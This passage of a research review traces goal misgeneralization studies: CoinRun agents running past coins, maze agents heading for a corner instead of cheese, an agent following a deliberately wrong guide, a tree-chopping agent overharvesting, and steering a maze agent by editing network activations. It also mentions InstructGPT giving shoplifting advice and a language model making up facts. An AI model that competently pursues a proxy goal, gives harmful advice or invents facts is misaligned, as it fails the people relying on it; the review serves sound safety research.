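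The pictures used to interpret each feature could also mislead, because they were the ones that activated it most. Coins might appear in most of them even if the feature gave coins only a little weight. Shimi questioned the comparison with Hilton's study as well, since the two analyses used different levels, and asked whether the researchers had recorded the critic's estimates in more than one episode.

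None of the authors replied in the thread. The 2022 paper addressed some of the objections with a different method. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared its average estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

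This comparison doesn't depend on a choice of features or on a single episode. It also includes the end of the level, where the coin always was during training. Removing the coin did not noticeably lower the critic's estimate even there, so the critic had not simply failed to detect a coin in an unfamiliar place. It had apparently learned to rely on other signs that reward was near.

An average can still miss small effects, or effects that differ from image to image. The researchers also mapped how sensitive the critic's estimate was to each part of the screen. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat. The new test also did not settle Hilton's question about where in the network the coin loses its influence.

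### Running through the wall

The critic's high estimates at the wall suggested that reaching the wall might be the actor's proxy goal too. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that an agent seeking a tall wall facing left would behave just like one that simply moves right. To tell these apart, they made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or return after passing through it.

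The agent reached the permeable wall in 114 cases, and every time it ran through and kept going right. In the typical episode that the researchers show, the critic's estimate was highest at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The actor then moved the agent away from that spot, so the actor's proxy was moving right, while the critic's was being at the wall. Later researchers examined whether moving right counts as a goal or only as a reflex.

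Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to the inductive biases of the two parts, which share the early layers that process the image but have separate later layers. A more concrete explanation may lie in what each part had to learn during training. The actor, which chooses the moves, could earn the reward with a general tendency to go right and the skill to get past obstacles, because the coin was always further to the right in the training levels. It never had to learn where to stop, because the episode ended as soon as the agent reached the coin.

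The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which it cannot do from a direction alone. In a hypothetical example, an agent is 100 steps from the coin and has a 10 percent chance of dying on the way. With the discount factor from the experiment, its expected return is about 0.9 × 9.05, or 8.1. An agent 5 steps from the coin with no danger left has an expected return of about 9.95. To tell these situations apart, the critic needs some sign of how close the end is and how many dangers remain. The wall is such a sign, and it is much larger on the screen than the coin.

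If this explanation is right, the actor and the critic each learned something sufficient for its own task, but training did not make them consistent beyond the wall. The agent never went there during training, so PPO had no experience from which to correct the actor for leaving the place to which the critic assigned high value. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's rule a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Moving right was a proxy for reaching the wall, which was itself a proxy for getting the coin.

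The mismatch also limits what anyone can infer about an agent from its critic. The researchers point out that even a critic that had learned the coin's true value could have trained an actor that pursued something else.

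## 2022: mazes, keys and chests, and a formal test for goal-directed failure

In CoinRun, going right helps in almost every level, so the agent's habit of running past coins might be specific to that game. Langosco and colleagues also ran three experiments in mazes, where an agent has to keep changing direction, and trained the agents as they had for CoinRun. They then proposed a formal test for whether a failing agent is still pursuing a goal.

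### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In Procgen's Maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. The size and layout of the maze, and normally the position of the cheese, change from level to level. Following Hubinger's proposal, the researchers kept the cheese in the top right corner throughout training, then tested the agent with cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Reaching the corner takes more skill than running right, because the route through an unfamiliar maze often leads away from the corner for a while, and an agent that only pressed "up" and "right" would get stuck in dead ends.

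The researchers then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region in the top right, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions earned more reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

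This result is less surprising if the agents learned to head for the top right and go to the cheese once they were near it. With a region of 5 by 5 squares, this rule would find the cheese in every training maze and waste few steps, so training would hardly discourage it. That region covers only 4 percent of a 25 by 25 maze, whereas the randomly placed coins that corrected the CoinRun agents could lie anywhere in the level, which may be why so few of them were enough. However, a narrow range of positions did not preserve the proxy in DeepMind's version of CoinRun.

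The graph for this series shows only average reward, not how the agents failed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the agent trained with a region of size 5. They mention that in some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner, which may have been a capability failure. They also report that the agents trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares.

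### A yellow gem or a red line

In the next experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which they put in a random place in each training maze so that its location wouldn't be a clue. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour.

The agent went to the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 runs. This count excludes runs in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent also occasionally got stuck in a corner, which is a capability failure. The researchers do not report how often this happened or whether the remaining 11 percent includes those runs.

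Whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, the agent was wrong according to the reward function. Here the agent was rewarded for collecting a yellow line, which did not determine whether color or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if they assume the agent was meant to collect lines.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in the experiment, found while trying to reproduce it. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In the levels Ramanauskas and Şimşek sampled, the line vanished in about half, but the gem vanished in only about 20 percent. They therefore call the original result relatively weak.

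A rough calculation suggests that the flaw does not explain all of it. If the two objects vanish independently, the agent sees only the gem in 40 percent of mazes, both objects in another 40 percent and neither in 10 percent. An agent with no preference, which goes to the visible object when it sees only one and otherwise chooses at random, would end up at the gem about 65 percent of the time, well below the actual agent's 89 percent.

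Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends. Both objects were always fully visible and in pure colours, so they were equally difficult for the agent. They trained more than 1,000 agents and recorded skill as well as preference. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while a randomly moving agent took 96. Because an agent steps on the other object by accident in about 20 percent of runs, they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it.

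Their first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial parameters and its training levels. Most kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their skill.

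This seems to happen because the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying mainly on the green grid went for the green line, and those relying on the red grid went for the yellow gem. They think the red line did not divide the agents the same way because the background pictures contain unequal amounts of each colour. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

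In that simpler setting, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. So the apparent general preference for colour over shape was partly an arbitrary choice of grid. Something else was also involved, because agents trained on a red line, which shows up in only one grid, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain this even split.

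The seed also affected which kind of failure occurred. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when each line in the test appeared in only one grid. The ten seeds that Langosco and colleagues used were too few to reveal such rare cases. However, Brown and Young found in 2026 that shape outweighed colour in their agents' choices.

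### More keys than chests

In Keys and Chests, the proxy is keys, which the agent needs to earn reward. The researchers adapted Heist, another Procgen game, to build the game Barnett had proposed, in which only opening chests earns reward and each chest uses up a key. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys the agent holds. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

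In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The goal "collect all the keys, then open the remaining chests" would also fit much of this behaviour.

Collecting extra keys only slightly reduces the agent's return. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 100-step detour lowers the value of a chest by about 10 percent, and the undiscounted reward does not fall at all if the agent still opens every chest in time. Yet the agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training.

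Some of the lost reward may have come from a different failure. The agent occasionally went after the keys in the on-screen display, which it could not pick up, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests. This is degradation, because the agent was no longer competent at collecting keys or opening chests, but its attraction to keys apparently caused the breakdown. A display full of keys was probably also unfamiliar, since chests were plentiful in training and keys would rarely have piled up. The researchers don't report how often either behaviour occurred, so the share of the lost reward due to distraction is unknown.

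### When agents should be expected to learn a proxy

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail when anything changes. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended goal during training but not in new situations.

A correlated proxy is needed almost by definition, because an agent that earned high reward in training must have been doing something that went along with reward. Whether varied training is also needed depends on how networks learn. The collapse of earlier agents trained on one version of a game fits the idea that it is, but the 2022 experiments did not test this, because all their trained agents had varied levels. A direct test would be to train agents on fewer and fewer levels, with the coin or cheese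 in a fixed place, and count both kinds of failure.

The researchers consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real-world problem requires varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee the failure, since the outcome then depends mostly on inductive biases.

They expect proxies to be easier to learn than intended goals, for either of two reasons. A proxy may depend on features that are simpler or that the network is biased towards learning. It may also be denser, so the agent makes progress on it more often. Like Hubinger and colleagues, they illustrate this with human evolution. People tend to care less about leaving descendants than about food and love, which come up far more often. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often achieve more of the true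 goal when trained to pursue a proxy.

The researchers give Keys and Chests as an example of a denser proxy, but it is not a very convincing one. The training mazes had fewer keys than chests, and opening a chest used up a key, so an agent that used all its keys would have picked up keys and opened chests equally often. A simpler explanation is that picking up a key was almost never a waste of time in training, so training didn't teach the agent when to stop. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results also complicate the idea that agents rely on the simpler feature, since the feature an agent relied on could depend on the background colours or the random seed.

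### Agents and devices

In all these experiments, the researchers watched an agent and named a goal that seemed to fit. Their formal definition replaces this impression with a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. Either the system is an agent, which here means that it acts to achieve a goal, or it is a device, which follows a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs.

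Orseau and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that the same system can be described either way and asks which description works better. A falling stone is easier to predict from the laws of motion than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

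The calculation starts from a trajectory, written τ (tau), which is the record of what a system observed and did in an episode. Langosco and colleagues define two probabilities for it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The upper formula gives the probability of the trajectory if the system is an agent. For each goal R on a list, it multiplies the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory by η_agt(R), the prior, which is the weight given to R before anyone has seen the behaviour. It then adds up the results. The lower formula does the same calculation over every fixed rule d.

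A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ) for its trajectories there. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The same method can estimate which goal the agent has. It multiplies each candidate goal's prior weight by the probability of the trajectory under that goal, so goals that predict the behaviour well gain weight. The experimenter does not have to guess which proxy the agent is pursuing, but the list of candidates must include it.

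### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition in a gridworld, a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Every square the agent could reach was a possible goal, with equal weight. They assumed that an agent makes a best move towards its goal with some probability and another move otherwise. They averaged over all values of that probability so that clumsy agents counted too. A device responded only to the kind of square in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square.

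The table gives the results as negative logarithms, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the usual place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent moves randomly | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal moved, agent reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

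In the second row, for goal misgeneralization, the scores differ by 15.9. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the trajectory is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times more probable if the system is an agent than if it is a device. For the capability failure, the difference is only 3, in favor of the device explanation, which would give a probability of agency of 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047. The reported probability of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is consistent with the scores having been rounded to 72 and 69.

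The scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. In the top two rows, the agent takes the shortest path to the goal's usual place, so the higher score for misgeneralization does not mean that the agent is less goal-directed. The higher score probably reflects a longer path, since longer paths tend to be less probable under either explanation.

The researchers generated all of these trajectories by rule, not with a trained network. Their capability failure was a series of 50 random moves, except that it would follow the old route to the goal if it happened to cross it. Guessing randomly among four directions 50 times gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device explanation therefore did about as well as random guessing and the agent explanation did slightly worse, so the low probability of agency reflects a small difference between two poor explanations. Orseau and colleagues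 had found the same pattern for 100 random moves, with scores of 141.64 for a device and 144.11 for an agent.

Real agents often fail in more regular ways, such as repeatedly jumping against the same crate, and the test may recognize some of these failures more easily. When Orseau and colleagues made a system run in circles for 25 steps, it scored 18.01 as a device and 37.48 as an agent. But if every square counts as a possible goal, the test could mistake an agent stuck in a corner for one whose goal is to be there.

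The verdict also depends on which fixed rules are available. One of Orseau and colleagues' example agents moves along walls as if its goal were to avoid bumping into them. A rule that turns whenever a wall is ahead explains this behavior much better than the goal does, scoring 20.09 against 45.55 (lower is better). A CoinRun agent that always moves right might likewise count as a device. Its failure, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, would then not meet the formal definition. Langosco and colleagues did not run the calculation on the CoinRun agent or their other trained agents.

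### Why the test does not scale

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard, and write that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals. In the gridworld, the squares provided a ready-made list of goals. In CoinRun, someone would have to decide whether to include reaching the coin, touching the wall, moving right, avoiding monsters and countless combinations of these, and how much weight to give each.

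The computation also quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. One way to find out how an agent with a particular goal would behave is to train one for that goal and watch it. Each of the team's training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so training an agent to reach each of even the small grid's 400 squares would take about 12,000 hours. A realistic list of possible goals for a video game would be far longer. The division into agents and devices is also awkward for systems made up of several agents.

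Researchers have since looked for more practical measures. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and tries a different one in more complex environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal, and deep neural networks may make it possible to scale this measure up. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues instead that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Orseau and colleagues had already called their probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

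## 2022: DeepMind's examples, and one agent that failed both ways

Langosco and colleagues designed their games so that pursuing a goal and pursuing its proxy would lead to different behavior. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind found the same failure without looking for it. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), they wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching a guide take it, then repeat the route once the guide had left. Their agent did this well, but it copied wrong routes as readily as right ones.

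Later that year, Shah and colleagues made this agent the main example in their paper on goal misgeneralization, alongside several smaller examples they had designed themselves. They also made the agent break down, so a single network shows both kinds of failure.

### Good guides and bad guides

The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres. It gains a point for entering the next sphere in a hidden order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it enters always earns a point. The order changes at random each episode, and its reverse works equally well. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a one in twelve chance of being right. In training, the agent often shared the landscape with a scripted guide that was programmed with the order and that disappeared and reappeared at random.

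Following this guide earned about as much reward as knowing the order, and it avoided the large penalty for naive exploration (DeepMind, 2022). The researchers also gave the network an extra training task, predicting where the guide was relative to the agent. This task didn't reward the agent for following the guide, but agents trained without it failed to solve the game even partially. The designers, who wanted agents to imitate, were therefore partly responsible for the agent's pull towards the proxy.

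Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent in two unfamiliar situations. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the guide with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and kept losing points. The agent observes its latest reward, so in principle it could have detected the penalties and started looking for the right order.

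The team ran 100 randomly generated tests with each kind of guide. The agent scored about as well as the expert when it was paired with the expert, and far below a random policy when it was paired with the anti-expert. *Cultural transmission videos*, a page of recordings from the same project, reports that the agent scored about as well as random movement both when it followed a guide that moved at random and when it had no guide.

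The scoring rules explain why following the anti-expert lost so many points. If the right order is A, B, C, D, E, a guide that repeatedly goes A, C, E, B, D is wrong at every step after the first. After ten spheres, an agent that followed the expert would have 10 points and one that followed this guide would have −8. An agent stuck in a corner would have 0, or 1 if it had entered a single sphere. Shah and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization can be significantly worse than a random failure, as it was with the anti-expert. But the agent that followed a random guide pursued the same proxy with the same skill and scored hardly any worse than it would have by moving randomly, so the harm from competently pursuing a proxy depends on where the proxy leads.

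### One network, two failures

The same trained network broke down in one test and pursued a proxy in the other, so the difference came from what the researchers changed, not from the network's design or training. The agent senses its surroundings with a grid of rays, each of which detects what it hits and how far away it is. Flipping the view probably disturbed information that all the agent's skills relied on. Swapping the guide left those skills intact and changed only one thing, which was that following the guide no longer led to reward.

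This explanation rests on one agent and two changes, and Shah and colleagues present the flipped view as an illustration, without an average score. But the explanation fits the CoinRun results, where changing the contrast disabled the agent and moving the coin did not. If it holds more widely, the kind of failure depends on both the agent and the kind of shift.

Other changes did not clearly produce either result. Bhoopchand and colleagues made the guide move randomly part of the time, which never happened in training. The agent could still work out and remember the route with up to 30 percent random movement, and could still follow the guide at 50 percent. In landscapes whose terrain and obstacles both went well beyond the training range, it followed almost perfectly but could no longer remember the route after the guide had gone, so it does not fit a simple division into capable and incapable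 agents.

Bhoopchand and colleagues were not surprised that the agent persisted despite penalties, because it had met only near-perfect guides in training. An agent following such a guide would rarely lose points, so it would get little practice at responding to losses. They hypothesized, but did not test, that training with a variety of guides, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, would teach the agent when to copy and when to explore.

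They also found that the agent repeated a wrong route after the guide had disappeared, which a reflex of moving towards a visible guide cannot explain. The agent must have remembered something, but the experiment doesn't show whether that was a path across the ground or an order of spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggested testing this by moving the spheres when the guide leaves.

### What it means to be capable of the intended goal

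Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent's behaviour fit an unintended goal and that the agent be capable of the intended one. They count an agent as capable of a task if, with a little further training, it can learn to do the task well more quickly than it could from scratch. They call this definition of "capable" provisional and hope others will improve on it.

The sphere-following agent is hard to classify under this definition. When it is paired with the anti-expert, it can score well only by finding the order through experiment, but Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it could not solve the task without a guide. If "capable" meant already able to do the task, this would be a capability failure. The agents-and-devices definition that Langosco and colleagues adopted does not require that ability, so an agent that follows a guide round obstacles would probably meet it, provided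 that "follow the guide" was on the list of possible goals.

Shah and colleagues classify the case as goal misgeneralization. They list the agent's relevant capabilities as getting around the environment and imitating another agent, not working out an order alone. Their looser meaning of "capable" could still justify the classification. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres. It learned first to follow the guide, then to remember, and eventually to find the order by experiment, after which it no longer needed the guide. They did not see agents learn to experiment without learning to follow first. A little more training might therefore have taught the sphere-following agent to explore, but Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent was trained separately in an easier world, and Shah and colleagues report no attempt to tune theirs in this way.

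An agent whose view is flipped upside down might relearn the game much faster than a beginner, because it only has to get used to the new picture. The definition would then count the agent as capable even while it was stuck. The definition would still not call its failure goal misgeneralization, because getting stuck does not fit any plausible goal. Being "capable" in this sense is clearly different from "acting competently", which is what most experimenters look for when they watch an agent play.

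### Shields: a result halfway between two goals

Shah and colleagues also built Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear instead. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

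The researchers trained ten agents on each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps) and tested them on 200-step episodes. For each length, they set aside the best and worst agents and ran the remaining eight for 100 episodes each. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience of a world without them. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters later in a long episode, so the situation becomes unfamiliar simply because the agent has been running for longer.

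After the monsters had gone, the 25-step agents kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones. By then, both were picking up shields at about the same rate as a random agent, which suggests that they had stopped seeking them. So training episodes could be shorter than the test, provided they included some time without monsters.

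But the 25-step agents did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues describe a range of possible goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present (the intended goal) to always preferring shields, and these agents ended up somewhere in between. On their project website, they write that the agent "doesn't switch completely" to apples. Anyone sorting every agent into right goal or wrong goal would have to draw a line somewhere along this range, and the rate of misgeneralization would depend on where they drew it.

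Unlike the standard CoinRun training levels, the short episodes contained evidence about the intended goal. The agents earned points for the apples they ate but never for picking up a shield. But always preferring shields worked well enough in 25-step episodes that training did not remove the preference.

### Trees: an agent that changes its own situation

In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, on a grid that starts with ten trees. There are no separate episodes, and the agent keeps learning as it acts. New trees grow more often when more trees are standing. With n trees left, the chance that a new one appears is

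0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

with a minimum of one in a million. This gives about 29 percent when nine trees are standing and 9 percent when one is. With none left, the chance drops to the minimum, so a new tree takes a million steps on average. The agent therefore does best by chopping less when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped any of the many trees around it. Every improvement in its chopping brought more reward. But as it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the grid it trained on, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It then learned to leave the last few trees alone. By the end, it hardly chopped when six or fewer trees were standing, and chopped much more when there were seven or more. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

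Shah and colleagues look at the agent just before the collapse. All its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", because the two goals called for different behaviour only once the agent had become skilled enough. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, the team concludes that continual learning does not remove the problem. Whenever an agent acts, it is being tested on what it learned from past experience, and some mistakes prevent it from learning any further.

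The evidence for a wrong goal is weaker here than in the sphere game. An agent that has never seen trees run out may not have learned that they can, and it needs little skill from training to keep chopping whatever is nearby. The experiment does show that a test before deployment could miss this kind of failure, since the agent would have passed until it became good at its task.

### How the examples were chosen

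Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization. In a comment under the forum post, a member of the team recalled how much work each one took. Monster Gridworld needed a lot of adjustment. In one early version, the agents learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, the agents moved somewhat randomly and never learned to plan a path, perhaps because apples and shields were so densely packed that planning helped little.

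Tree Gridworld started as a continual-learning version of the monster game. Agents in that version usually failed to learn even to collect shields, so the team removed the shields to get an agent that learned. By contrast, an example with the language model Gopher worked immediately. After ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum, Gopher asked questions such as "What's 6?" even when there were no unknowns.

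The team also dropped many attempts. In one, they tested whether a language model that summarized news articles would make up facts when it summarized essays that contained no facts. It sometimes did, but the commenter's overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it competently pursued a wrong goal. Leaving out results like this one makes goal misgeneralization look more common, compared with breaking down, than it was in the team's own trials.

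Two of the five main examples needed no such coaxing. One was InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured such advice. That leaves the sphere-following agent, which Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* as an example they didn't design. That is true of the agent, but someone had to program the test's guide to always go the wrong way, which made it close to the worst possible partner for an agent that follows.

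To measure how likely the failure is, Shah and colleagues proposed counting how many fixed features of training produce it when varied. The sphere-following agent shows how such a count might look:

| What changed | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| View flipped vertically | Got stuck |
| Guide always wrong | Followed it competently |
| Guide's movement up to 30 percent random | Still learned and remembered the route |
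| Terrain and obstacles well beyond the training range | Followed the guide but forgot the route |

One change in four produced goal misgeneralization, but that fraction means very little because the researchers chose the changes for their own purposes. A serious count would need a rule for listing features, since any environment has countless fixed features, from gravity to the colour of the sky. It would also need a rule for how far to vary each one, since making a guide occasionally wrong and making it always wrong both change the same feature but could produce different results.

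When they announced their paper, Shah and colleagues also invited researchers to add cases to a public spreadsheet of goal misgeneralization. Such a list can show how varied the failure is, but not how often it happens, because it leaves out the agents that broke down or did what their designers wanted. Ramanauskas and Şimşek included the maze agents that lost their skill or had no preference, but they studied only one pair of features, colour and shape.

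## 2023: looking inside a maze agent for its goals

Experiments up to 2022 mostly inferred an agent's goal from where it went. Mini and colleagues looked for the goal inside the agent's network. They studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others, so researchers can compare what the same network does in each case.

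### When the agent goes to the corner

The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The agent starts at the bottom left, and its paths to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239, leaving out those with cheese in the training region and those without a decision square, where the agent has no choice to make.

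The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the mazes where the two goals could be distinguished. So although the researchers picked this agent because it pursues a proxy goal, it usually did what its designers wanted in these mazes. Not all of the other 28.6 percent were proxy pursuit, because the agent sometimes reached neither target. Mini and colleagues don't say how often this happened, but *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a study of the same agent posted on LessWrong in July 2023, describes it as getting stuck only very rarely, so most of these failures were probably proxy pursuit.

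To find out whether the choice followed a pattern, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression. This method multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, here the probability that the agent will reach the cheese. They fitted the weights on 80 percent of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest. Three features predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy:

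- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time, so predicting from the three distances eliminates a little over a third of the errors. All three weights were negative, meaning the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was further away. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most: accuracy fell to 75.9 percent without it, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Those two are closely correlated, so each can largely replace the other.

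Mini and colleagues' boldest conclusion was that visual closeness to the cheese, measured as straight-line distance, activates the agent's pursuit of it. If the agent simply maximized its return, its behavior would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, because each step delays the reward, but not on how close the cheese looked on the screen. The effect of straight-line distance is the least secure of the three. In a reply under their first write-up, the researchers reported that this distance had not helped in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs. They also repeated the analysis on 13 maze agents trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The weight for straight-line distance was zero in three agents and positive in one, whereas the other two weights were negative in all 13.

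### Channels that follow the cheese

The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Each number, called an activation, shows how strongly one part of the picture matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, so later channels can respond to more complicated patterns. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each with 16 by 16 activations, for a total of 32,768.

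Mini and colleagues displayed these channels while they moved the cheese around a maze. In 11 of the 128 channels, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. Channel 55, the one they studied most, has positive activations where the cheese is and mostly negative ones elsewhere.

A pattern that follows the cheese might still have no effect on what the agent does. To test whether it did, the researchers ran the network on one maze and recorded the activations in the 11 channels. Then they ran it on another maze, stopped halfway, replaced the activations in those channels with the recorded ones, and let the network finish. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved to its location in the recorded maze.

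| Channels swapped | What the researchers measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking | How often the likeliest move at the decision square changed (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| 11 cheese-tracking | Average change in move probabilities over the whole maze (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | Average change in move probabilities over the whole maze (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

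The first row shows that the channels affect the agent's choices, largely through the cheese's location. The last column should be below 100 percent, since two cheese locations often call for the same move. The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry some other information about the maze.

The changes in the other two rows are small, partly because they are averages over every square, including many where only one move makes sense. As expected, the cheese's location affected the results for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the random ones. However, swapping the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect than swapping random ones, even when the cheese was in the same place. The researchers found these results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicted and suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves.

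In the CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues examined, by contrast, a late layer seemed to contain no information about the coin. The difference may come from training, since the CoinRun agent could earn its reward without locating the coin, while the maze agent had to find the cheese within a region of 25 squares. A convolutional filter also works the same way everywhere in the image, so one that learned to detect cheese in the top right would detect it in the bottom left too. The maze agent's ability to detect the cheese could therefore carry over to new mazes even if its tendency to go to the cheese did not.

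### Redirecting the agent by changing one number

If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, putting a false location in them should send the agent somewhere else. Mini and colleagues picked a square in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55, and set that activation to +5.5 each time the network chose a move, leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. The agent often walked to the chosen square, even past real cheese.

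To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how probable each correct move was along the direct path to the target. Their score for a path of t steps is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

For example, if the correct moves on a four-step path have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.324 and the score is the fourth root of that, about 0.75. Taking the root keeps long paths from scoring lower just because they are long.

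In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all possible targets was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. These scores are not success rates. An agent that makes the correct move with probability 0.647 at every step would walk a ten-step path without deviating only about once in 80 attempts, although it could also stray and come back.

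Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

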